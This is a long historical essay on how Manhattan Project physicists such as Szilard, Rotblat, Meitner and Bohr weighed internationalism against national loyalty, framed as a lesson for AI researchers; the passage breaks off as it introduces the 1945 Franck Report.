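# Atomic scientists between internationalism and national loyalty, and what their record means for AI researchers

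## International physics and the race with Germany, 1939–1944

Physicists in the United States, Britain and Canada built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. Many of them believed they had duties both to the state they worked for and to humanity as a whole. These duties conflicted even before the work had properly begun. Over the next fifty years, as scientists on both sides of the Cold War faced this conflict, some advised leaders in private or signed petitions, some passed secrets to a rival power, and a very few refused the work. Writers on artificial intelligence now return to their record because some of the people building the most capable AI systems face a similar conflict.

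Internationalism is the view that scientists owe duties to humanity, or to the world community of science, that can limit what they owe their own state. National loyalty is the view that scientists owe secrecy and special service to their own country or its allies. Few of the physicists held purely to either view. A refugee from Hitler could value people of all nations equally and conclude, for that reason, that the Americans had to have the bomb before the Germans.

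### Physics before the war

In the 1920s, young physicists routinely built their careers across borders. Students went to Göttingen, where Max Born and James Franck taught, and to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took his doctorate in Göttingen. The Jewish Review of Books' *The Nuclear Option* describes the physics colloquium at the University of Berlin in those years, with Albert Einstein and Max Planck in the front rows and Lise Meitner as the only woman professor in the room.

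Physicists published their results in journals that anyone could read, which earned them credit and let strangers find their mistakes. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that even the scientists who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries abhorred secrecy and expected it to pervert research as well as slow it down.

From 1933, Hitler's government drove Jewish scientists out of German universities. Born and Franck left Göttingen. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had worked in Berlin, went to England and then to New York. Meitner, an Austrian of Jewish origin, fled Berlin in the summer of 1938 and settled in Stockholm. Enrico Fermi left Italy some months later because the Fascist race laws affected his Jewish wife. These people knew the regimes at first hand, and this influenced what they did next. Henry Smyth's official American history, *Atomic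 Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), credits a small foreign-born group around Szilard with the early push for both secrecy and government support. Smyth wrote that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realized what needed doing.

### Fission and the material for a bomb

The discovery of fission came out of the old network. Meitner kept working with the Berlin chemist Otto Hahn by letter, and when they met in Copenhagen in November 1938 she objected to his latest findings and urged him to check them. A few weeks later Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Their further experiments, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, showed that each split released a great deal of energy. If it also released neutrons,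 those neutrons could split more nuclei. Such a chain reaction might run steadily in a reactor to produce power, or fast enough to explode.

Ordinary uranium, however, cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Plutonium is made from common uranium in reactors. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need little enough uranium-235 for an aircraft to carry. After that, producing the fissile material was a far greater obstacle than the physics, which is why the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost nearly two billion dollars and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak.

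General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from 1942, wanted each person to know their own job and as little as possible about the whole. Oppenheimer and others at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon, fought this policy because it slowed the work. Where it was enforced, it also left people with no independent way to judge the purpose of their work or Germany's progress.

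### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, years before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists correctly thought his mechanism for a chain reaction unworkable, and they suspected him of wanting money from the patent.

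Szilard had no job or home when news of fission reached him in January 1939. He again asked for secrecy, and Fermi, by then at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

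On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he correctly assumed was working on the same problem. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy, and weeks passed without a cable. The French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

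Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then persuaded Fermi to delay publication. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go with the majority. He changed his mind after the French note because he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the decisive number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished.

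The full proposal went to Paris on 31 March in a telegram signed by the Austrian émigré Victor Weisskopf. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt secured their priority, but the journals would hold back printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical and that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he went along. His draft letter to his own institute spoke of cooperation among all laboratories "outside the dictatorship countries". No government had asked for the scheme, and it served no single state. It was meant to preserve an international community of physicists while excluding the dictatorships' laboratories.

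Joliot-Curie refused. His team first cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that these were a different, harmless kind. The final cable said only that Joliot-Curie had studied the question and favoured publishing now. Weart reconstructed a longer list of motives from papers and interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in the fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. He thought his group might lose the money it needed to develop industrial nuclear power in France if others published first, and that private copies would probably reach Germany anyway. His motives were partly internationalist, but quite a lot of his reasoning concerned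 French industry and his own laboratory's standing.

At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of the physics department, made the decision, and he gave up on keeping the results secret. One of his reasons was mistaken. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew the results and took this as proof of a leak, but Szilard had told Goldhaber under a pledge of secrecy.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Whatever the merits of Joliot-Curie's reasons for publishing, the paper helped start the German programme that Szilard had wanted to prevent.

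### Self-censorship in 1940

In 1940 American physicists managed to keep some of their results secret, which they had failed to do in 1939. By then war had broken out, and scientists in France, Germany and Britain were already withholding their work. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was almost zero, which made carbon suitable for building a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper that predicted the element now called plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, then published the first step towards that element, drawing protests from as far away as Britain.

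Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a National Research Council committee, took advantage of the uproar. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them later under their original dates. The government took no part beyond an admiral's suggestion, at a meeting in April, that the physicists censor themselves.

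The carbon measurement was probably the most valuable result they withheld. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940, got it wrong, and committed to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also led allies to pass over carbon, first the French physicists who escaped to England and then the British.

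### The Einstein letter

While Szilard was trying to keep fission research from Germany, he was also trying to interest the American government in it. In July 1939 he and Eugene Wigner, also a Hungarian refugee, feared that Germany would buy up uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to ask Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians, to send a warning. Wigner insisted that the State Department have a chance to object first. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to President Roosevelt, then offered to deliver a letter to the president in person. Szilard drafted the letter, and *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Einstein signed it because Roosevelt knew who he was and did not know Szilard.

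The letter, dated 2 August 1939, accomplished less than its fame suggests. It warned of German research and urged an American response. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, which promised $6,000 for graphite, but nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium until the spring of 1940. Although Szilard had campaigned hard against publication, he then sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to make a reactor work and asked the editor to hold it. He had Einstein write that the paper would appear in print unless someone stopped it, and this led to another meeting.

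In June 1940 Briggs convened an advisory group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and told them it would dissolve at the end of the day. He feared that if the spending produced nothing, Congress would ask why the government had listened to people who were not long-standing citizens. Their citizenship status thus made the refugees who had raised the alarm a loyalty problem from the start. Roosevelt did not approve a serious programme until October 1941.

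### What the Allies knew about the German programme

The belief that Germany was ahead was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and the German War Office had heard about chain reactions in April 1939. Germany also still had Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. Once the war cut off publication and letters, physicists on the Allied side had to guess at German progress.

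In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and labour were short. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a fission explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) instead credited German physicists with a quiet consensus to play down the bomb so that Hitler would not get one. Historians contest that claim, and the shortages explain the decision well enough without it.

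According to the same Federation article, British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. Better evidence came late in 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission, entered Strasbourg and found that the Germans had no large-scale project. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Alex Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), writes that Groves himself became convinced of this at the end of November or the start of December, and that he tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working.

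### Rotblat, Meitner and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project. He explained why in a 1985 article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined to deter Hitler. In a passage reproduced in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled believing that only an Allied bomb could stop the Germans from using theirs, and said he never meant anyone to use the Allied bomb, even against Germany.

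In March 1944 Joseph Rotblat was living with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, when Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and the remark felt to him like the betrayal of an ally. Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, talked to him about a coming arms race between East and West. Late in the year, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos.

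Los Alamos security then accused Rotblat, in a thick dossier, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He used the dates in the dossier to refute the charge. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody his reasons for leaving. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

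He later tried to explain why his colleagues had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would argue about the bomb's use after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. This is one man's harsh impression, drawn from conversations before he announced that he intended to leave and from others long afterwards. His account matches an article in CERN Courier on at least one point, that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources for a bomb.

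Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* repeats the usual story that Rotblat alone left the Manhattan Project once the Nazi threat had ended. His reason for leaving is disputed, but the news that Germany had given up on a bomb is clearly a better explanation than Groves's remark, since Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the remark. In a 1998 interview for the National Security Archive, he said that he had doubted that Germany would build a bomb from his first months at Los Alamos, stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, and resigned when he learned that they had given up. The New York Review of Books reported in 2005 that he had told a correspondent the same.

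The other dispute is whether Rotblat chose to leave at all. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the project pushed him out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to visit Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist, and it suited Chadwick to remove non-British members from his team. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick wanted Rotblat's cyclotron experience back in Liverpool. Brown calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble".

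The row over the French surfaced in December 1944, but OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department page, puts his request to leave in November. If that is right, the row cannot have caused the request, though it may well explain why permission came so easily. Rotblat may have wanted to leave just when his superiors wanted him gone. But the November date seems to come from Rotblat himself, so it is not conclusive.

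Meitner refused earlier than Rotblat, and her objection, unlike his, did not depend on what Germany was doing. Invited to join the British scientists at Los Alamos, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which traces the words to Ruth Sime's biography, dates the invitation to 1943, while the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project Lise Meitner* gives 1942. The later year is more likely because Los Alamos opened only in 1943. Undark connects her decision to her time as a nurse near the Russian front in the First World War. She had as much reason as anyone to fear a German bomb, and she refused while most of her colleagues still thought Germany was working on one. After Hiroshima, the press nevertheless invented a role for her in the bomb's creation.

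### Was there a race?

Belfield wrote his essay as a warning to people who might one day back a crash programme in AI. He argues that the United States would not have "sprinted" for the bomb unless scientists had advocated it and volunteered for it. They did so because they believed they were racing Hitler, but no rival had a serious programme during the war. Their main effect was therefore to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since the US government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of national income a year on the project in peacetime. Belfield suggests that the chances of controlling the bomb might have been much better if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He pairs the case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts feared hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number at four.

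A reader commented that this is hindsight, and that with so much uncertain, one has to weigh the possible outcomes, including a murderous totalitarian regime getting the bomb first. Belfield largely accepts this. He had already written in his essay that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", and in his reply he calls their actions in 1939–42 defensible.

He could have conceded more. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, eight months before the Germans decided against theirs. Until that decision, in June 1942, even a perfect spy in Berlin could have reported only that the matter was open. It seems wrong to call the early fear a mistake, because it was a forecast about a real programme with terrible stakes, and Rabi's point about the ten per cent was that even low odds of such a danger justify acting. The refugees may also have contributed to the German failure by keeping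 the carbon figure secret.

The estimate of a decade is also uncertain. The Einstein letter led to the purchase of some graphite, but by the time Roosevelt approved the project, the Frisch–Peierls calculation had given both Britain and America a stronger reason to proceed. It is not clear that the project depended on the letter. Belfield's claim is more plausible if it covers advocacy by physicists in general, including Frisch and Peierls, but it is very hard to picture what would have happened without any of that advocacy.

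Another reader complained that Belfield had chosen cases that fit his argument. The essay does mention one that doesn't fit, since American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its first bomb and it took four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim about how often states imagine their races.

His argument is much stronger for the period after the summer of 1943. By then someone on the Allied side had good evidence that Germany was out of the race, but it did not reach, or did not persuade, the people who were working on the bomb because they feared a German one. Even Rotblat, who could see from the scale of the American effort that a Germany at war was unlikely to match it, waited for positive proof, which existed by December 1944. Szilard stayed, and in 1945 petitioned against the bomb's use from inside the project. Belfield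 now thinks that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. The record at Los Alamos supports this, since Rotblat is the only scientist who came there because of Hitler and is known to have left when that reason no longer applied.

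## Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, 1943–1950

Niels Bohr had told Rotblat that he expected an arms race between East and West, but he stayed with the bomb project and tried to change what governments would do with the bomb. From early 1944 he urged British and American leaders to tell the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, that the bomb was coming. He wanted them to propose international control before anyone used the bomb, through an agreement or a body that would supervise atomic weapons, materials and plants in every country. Bohr, a Danish citizen working for the British, believed that only statesmen could make this decision, so he argued for internationalism from inside a national project and almost always in private.

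Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* recounts that early in 1943 Bohr turned down a secret invitation to Britain because he did not think anyone could build a bomb during the war. That September he had to flee to Sweden, along with thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent, and the British then flew him to England. There James Chadwick told him how far work on the bomb had gone, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side, asked him to strengthen the British team in America. Bohr agreed and, with Anderson's knowledge, also took his political ideas to America.

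### The argument

Bohr made his case in a letter to Winston Churchill in May 1944, in a memorandum to President Roosevelt that July and in a second memorandum in March 1945. He later published long passages from the two memoranda in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). Put together, the three documents contain roughly this argument:

1. Other countries can build the bomb. Physicists all over the world knew the principles before the war, and the American project had needed less effort than anyone expected and kept finding easier ways to make the material. By March 1945 Bohr thought that any nation with large industrial resources might soon manage it.
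2. Without an agreement, countries will compete for the weapon in secret. The lasting danger may outweigh any temporary advantage for the country that is ahead.
3. The usual kinds of control cannot prevent a secret competition. Countries would have to share scientific information and open their industry to one another, including their military preparations.
4. No country will open itself up like this unless the others do the same and all of them gain security from it. They can test each other's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede.
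5. The country in the lead has to raise the matter early, while it can still do so as friendly advice. If it waits until rivals are well advanced with their own preparations, the approach will look like coercion, and no great nation can be expected to accept that.

Bohr's argument implied that Roosevelt and Churchill should approach Stalin during the war. In the passages he published, Bohr wrote only of "partners" and "powers", but in his memorandum to Roosevelt he also warned that Russian physicists, judging by their pre-war work, would be interested in nuclear problems.

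Bohr also believed that the danger would make agreement easier. Every great power would have the same reason to fear an arms race, and the problem was so new that they had no old quarrels over it. He hoped cooperation on the bomb would then help the allies settle their older disputes. This is the most optimistic part of his argument, and he gave very little evidence for it beyond the good relations among physicists before the war.

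As a first step, Bohr wanted the governments only to ask each other what they would do if atomic energy turned out to be practical. Nobody would have to hand over a design, and he assured Roosevelt that approaching the Soviet Union need not delay the project's immediate military aims.

Bohr was much vaguer about what would come after that. In March 1945 he proposed a standing committee of experts attached to an international security organisation, and he wanted every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to be open to international control. He thought the special plants needed to make bomb material would make supervision easy, "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed". But a secretive state would refuse to guarantee that right. Bohr set out no stages, so it is unclear whether the Americans would share information before or after the Soviets let inspectors in.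 He did not explain what would happen to a country that turned inspectors away, or to bombs the United States had already built. He meant to leave such details to experts appointed by the governments, which is reasonable for an opening conversation. Still, one of Stalin's first questions would surely have been whether the Americans intended to stop making bombs, and Bohr had no answer.

### Frankfurter, Kapitsa and Churchill

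Anderson and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, sympathised with Bohr but did not want to back him officially. Bohr went instead to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and adviser to Roosevelt whom he already knew. Frankfurter had heard of the project in general terms, although nobody had formally cleared him to know about it. Early in 1944 he took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt. The evidence for Roosevelt's interest at this stage is Frankfurter's own account. He reported that the president was impressed and wanted Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt hoped to discuss the matter.

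When Bohr reached London in April, a letter from Pyotr Kapitsa was waiting for him at the Soviet embassy. Kapitsa was a Russian physicist who had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there in 1934. He had heard of Bohr's escape and invited him and his family to the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service thought the letter might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. Together they wrote a reply in which Bohr warmly declined.

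The Russian physicist Yuri Smirnov, a veteran of the Soviet weapons programme, rejects this reading of the invitation in *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet “Witnesses”*, writing alongside Zubok in a 1994 issue of a journal of Cold War documents. He cites Kapitsa's letter to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which asked permission to offer Bohr hospitality and added that the offer made sense even if Bohr could not accept. The letter is good evidence that Kapitsa was worried about a friend, but weaker evidence of why officials let him send the invitation. The exchange with Kapitsa later did Bohr a lot of harm.

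Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had helped arrange the meeting but feared that Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper" would make him hard for a very busy prime minister to follow. Churchill spent much of the time bickering with his own science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly got to speak. Physics World reports that Churchill asked Cherwell whether the man was talking about politics or physics. Churchill thought the new bomb would just be bigger than existing bombs and would not change the principles of war.

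Six days later Bohr tried again in a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), which is so deferential that a reader could easily miss its point. He praised the laboratories and the friendship between Britain and the United States at length, then suggested that the chance of a future competition "might therefore perhaps influence the judgment of the statesmen". He did not mention the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply to the letter.

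### Roosevelt and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt was far more welcoming. He talked with Bohr at length on 26 August 1944, praised his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill. On 7 September Bohr sent him a follow-up letter, which a Soviet physics journal printed in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). Bohr wrote that any leak about American success had probably already spurred on work elsewhere, and that the victorious powers would presumably all gain access to German expertise. He also suggested that scientists who had known each other before the war might help to prepare the ground for an agreement. Oppenheimer thought this suggestion may have had "unhappy consequences". A suspicious reader could have taken it as a request for permission to talk to Russian physicists about the bomb.

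Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park in mid-September and initialled a short record of their conversation. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* gives the text, which uses the British code name for atomic energy. The two leaders rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and seek an international agreement. They wrote that it might perhaps, "after mature consideration", be used against Japan, and that their countries should go on collaborating after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill then wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

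Bohr's letters with Kapitsa caused most of the suspicion, and his talks with Frankfurter added to it. Several officials defended him. *Bush's Memo of Conference* describes a meeting on 22 September between Roosevelt, Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. Roosevelt was disturbed that Frankfurter knew about the project, although Frankfurter himself had brought him Bohr's ideas. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr's importance and noted that he had declined the Russian invitation. But Bohr's ideas had reached Bush badly garbled. He believed they involved immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war. The next day, Bush and General Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret matters, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

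Bohr kept his freedom and learned of the order only later. But he lost his means of reaching Roosevelt and never got to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The American copy of the aide-mémoire then went missing. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials in charge had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* prints it with the covering note.

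Oppenheimer blamed the outcome on a "total misunderstanding" of Bohr's proposal. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk privately to Stalin first. He had not asked anyone to announce the bomb to the world, and thought a public explanation should come only if the two sides agreed and the bomb worked. Oppenheimer's correction is fair, but it probably would not have persuaded Churchill, who still opposed telling Stalin anything in July 1945. Roosevelt is harder to judge. He encouraged Bohr in August 1944 but signed an order to watch him that September, and he may simply have agreed with whoever he was talking to.

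### The meeting with Terletsky

Bohr returned to Denmark after the war. In November 1945 Yakov Terletsky, a physicist from Moscow University, came to his institute with a letter of introduction from Kapitsa. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police and the Soviet atomic project, had sent him. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, points out that Terletsky was a poor choice for getting information, since he had spent less than a week learning the basics of nuclear technology. But his ignorance suited Beria, because it meant he could not reveal to Bohr how much the Soviets knew.

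Half a century later Pavel Sudoplatov, the secret police officer who ran the operation, claimed in his memoirs that Bohr had given away a vital secret. In his version, the first Soviet reactor would not start, Terletsky showed Bohr a drawing, and Bohr pointed to the source of the problem. A few months after the book was published, Beria's report to Stalin was found in a Russian archive, and the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) published it with commentaries.

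The evidence contradicts Sudoplatov's story of a failed reactor. The Soviets began building the reactor only in 1946, and it started up that December without trouble. In his covering memo, Beria told Stalin that Terletsky had met Bohr on 14 and 16 November 1945 and asked him questions prepared in Moscow. Neither the memo nor the record of Bohr's answers contains any hint of a failed reactor. Smirnov compared the answers with Smyth's official history, published by the American government that August, and found that almost everything in them was already public. A Russian translation of Smyth's book was ready for the printer before Terletsky and Bohr met.

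Bohr refused a secret meeting, and according to his son Aage, he warned Danish, British and American intelligence beforehand. Aage sat in on both conversations as a witness. When Terletsky asked for an exact physical constant, Bohr would not give it. He also claimed not to know what material the bombs dropped on Japan contained, which Wellerstein thinks was a lie.

The best evidence for Sudoplatov's claim is a half-page evaluation by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, who wrote that Bohr had made an important remark about how efficiently a bomb uses its uranium. Some journalists took the file as confirmation. But Kurchatov only recommended that three theorists look into the remark, and both Smirnov and Wellerstein suspect that he was being polite about an operation his own superior had organised. A public lecture Bohr gave that October is more awkward. A reader of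 Wellerstein's article, citing Bohr's collected works, notes that a Danish newspaper reported Bohr giving a figure in the lecture for American production of uranium-235. The reader believes that the figure was not in Smyth's book, and Groves sent a man to Denmark to tell Bohr to discuss only what the book contained.

Bohr said far more about politics. He told Terletsky that international control was the only defence against the bomb, that no nation could keep atomic energy for itself, and that scientists resented seeing great discoveries become the property of a few politicians. Smirnov remarks that the secret police thus delivered Bohr's message to Stalin's desk.

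Some thirty years later, Terletsky recalled that Bohr had wanted every country, above all Russia, to have the bomb so that nobody would use it. This is a version of the parity argument, the claim that the world is safer when two rivals hold a weapon than when only one does. Nothing like it appears in the report to Stalin. That report is imperfect, since Terletsky and an interpreter who did not understand the physics reconstructed Bohr's answers from memory. But it is safer to trust than the later recollection, because they wrote it within days and it agrees with everything Bohr had told Western leaders.

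Bohr's view that secrecy was useless was close to the reasoning of the scientists who passed information to Moscow. Shortly before the meeting, the British diplomat Roger Makins told Groves that Bohr saw no essential secrets left to keep from the Soviet government. Unlike the spies, Bohr asked governments to share the information and left the decision to them.

### The open world

The United Nations took up some of Bohr's ideas in its talks on atomic energy from 1946, but the talks soon stalled. Bohr decided that they should have begun with openness. In May 1948 he sent a new memorandum to George Marshall, the American Secretary of State, and in June he went to Washington to argue for it. He wanted the United States to offer immediate openness to every country that would do the same. Bohr hoped that Marshall would make the offer in his upcoming speech to the United Nations in Paris, but Marshall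 did not.

On 9 June 1950 Bohr published his *Open Letter to the United Nations*. In it he recounted his private efforts and called for an "open world", in which people in every country would have access to information about social conditions, technical enterprises and military preparations in all the others.

In 1944 Bohr had proposed openness as a concession that countries would make as part of an agreement on the bomb. By 1950 he wanted openness first, because he thought no agreement was possible until countries trusted each other more. He also wanted far more of it. Stalin would have found it hard enough to accept inspectors in factories, and Bohr now wanted foreigners to be able to learn about every part of Soviet life. He conceded, in careful language, that this would mean greater changes for countries building new societies "in temporary seclusion".

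Bohr's tactics also changed. In 1944 his plan depended on Stalin's consent, so the approach had to be friendly and private. In the 1948 memorandum, which he reprinted in the letter, he argued that an offer of openness would do good even if others refused it, because refusing would be an admission that they lacked confidence in their own cause. He may have been right, but this was an argument for publicly embarrassing a rival. In March 1945 he had warned that a late approach would look like coercion, and it is hard to see how the Soviet government could have taken this one any other way.

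The letter came out at a bad time. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the previous August, the United States had decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and the Korean War broke out sixteen days later. Campaigners for the Stockholm appeal, a Communist-backed petition to abolish nuclear weapons, encouraged Bohr to join them, but he strongly objected because he thought any approach had to start from a full exchange of information. He later decided not to sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 for the same reason. He went back to approaching statesmen in confidence and, as Aaserud puts it, had little success. In 1985 the Soviet journal printed his letter to Roosevelt as evidence against the American atomic monopoly, with only a sentence on the open world.

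### What an approach to Stalin could have changed

Bohr was right that the secret would not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five years after his memorandum to Roosevelt. However, as Oppenheimer noted, Bohr had expected such projects to become easier for other nations than they did.

Bohr did not know that Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project. An approach to Stalin would still have served Bohr's main purpose, which was to show that the Americans were willing to discuss the weapon with an ally before they used it. Because Stalin knew about the project, he also knew that his allies were hiding it from him. The secrecy therefore achieved less than Churchill supposed, and it damaged some of the trust that Bohr was worried about, though there may not have been much to lose.

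At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, after the first test, President Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon that might be used against Japan. Stalin wished him luck. Oppenheimer called Truman's approach "carrying casualness rather far". The exchange did not test Bohr's proposal, because Truman did not ask Stalin for anything or offer him a part in controlling the weapon.

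The first of two serious objections to the proposal is that an official approach in 1944 might have persuaded Stalin to take the bomb more seriously, and sooner. He put Beria in charge of the Soviet project only after Hiroshima. Bohr's letter of September 1944 partly answers this by saying that leaks had probably already sped up rival work, but a message from Roosevelt would have carried much more weight than a leak.

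The other objection is that Bohr's plan required Stalin to open a country he ruled through secrecy and fear. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr enormously, wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have changed history. Bohr knew how Communist governments treated the truth, but he hoped a new situation would produce new behaviour. He once joked that it would be "another experimental arrangement", as in quantum theory, where what physicists observe depends on how they set up the experiment. Oppenheimer thought the attempt would at least have been good for the Americans, who might have lost their "rather blasphemous sense of omnipotence" and their faith in secrecy.

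Historians emphasise different parts of the episode. Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) gives what the editors of the *Bulletin* call the fullest account of Bohr's efforts before Hiroshima. The Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations, in its memorial to Sherwin (SHAFR, 2022), describes how the book leads from Bohr's attempt to win Stalin's cooperation to the decisions that ended in the bombing of Japan and the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. In this account, the leaders had a real alternative. Aaserud pays more attention to Bohr's whisper, his unofficial channels and his correspondence with Kapitsa. He is more reserved about the implications, asking in *Niels Bohr’s Political Crusade during World War II* what general lessons, "if any", the episode holds for scientists in politics. Jacob Hamblin, commenting on Wellerstein's article, recalled that when he read *A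 World Destroyed* as a student, he sympathised instead with Churchill's instinct to lock Bohr up.

The later negotiations failed, as Bohr had predicted they would if the Americans waited, but they would also have failed if Stalin was never going to agree, so their failure can't settle whether an earlier approach would have worked. Stalin would probably have refused in 1944 too, or accepted the talks and kept working on a bomb. But Bohr had a good case for trying, because the Americans could have held the first conversation without revealing any technical secrets and continued their own bomb project whatever Stalin answered.

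## The Franck Report and the petition against using the bomb, 1945

Bohr took his case to heads of government in person. In June and July 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago tried to influence the same leaders from much lower positions, first by sending a report through official channels and then by signing a petition. Their aim was more urgent than Bohr's. They wanted to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without warning.

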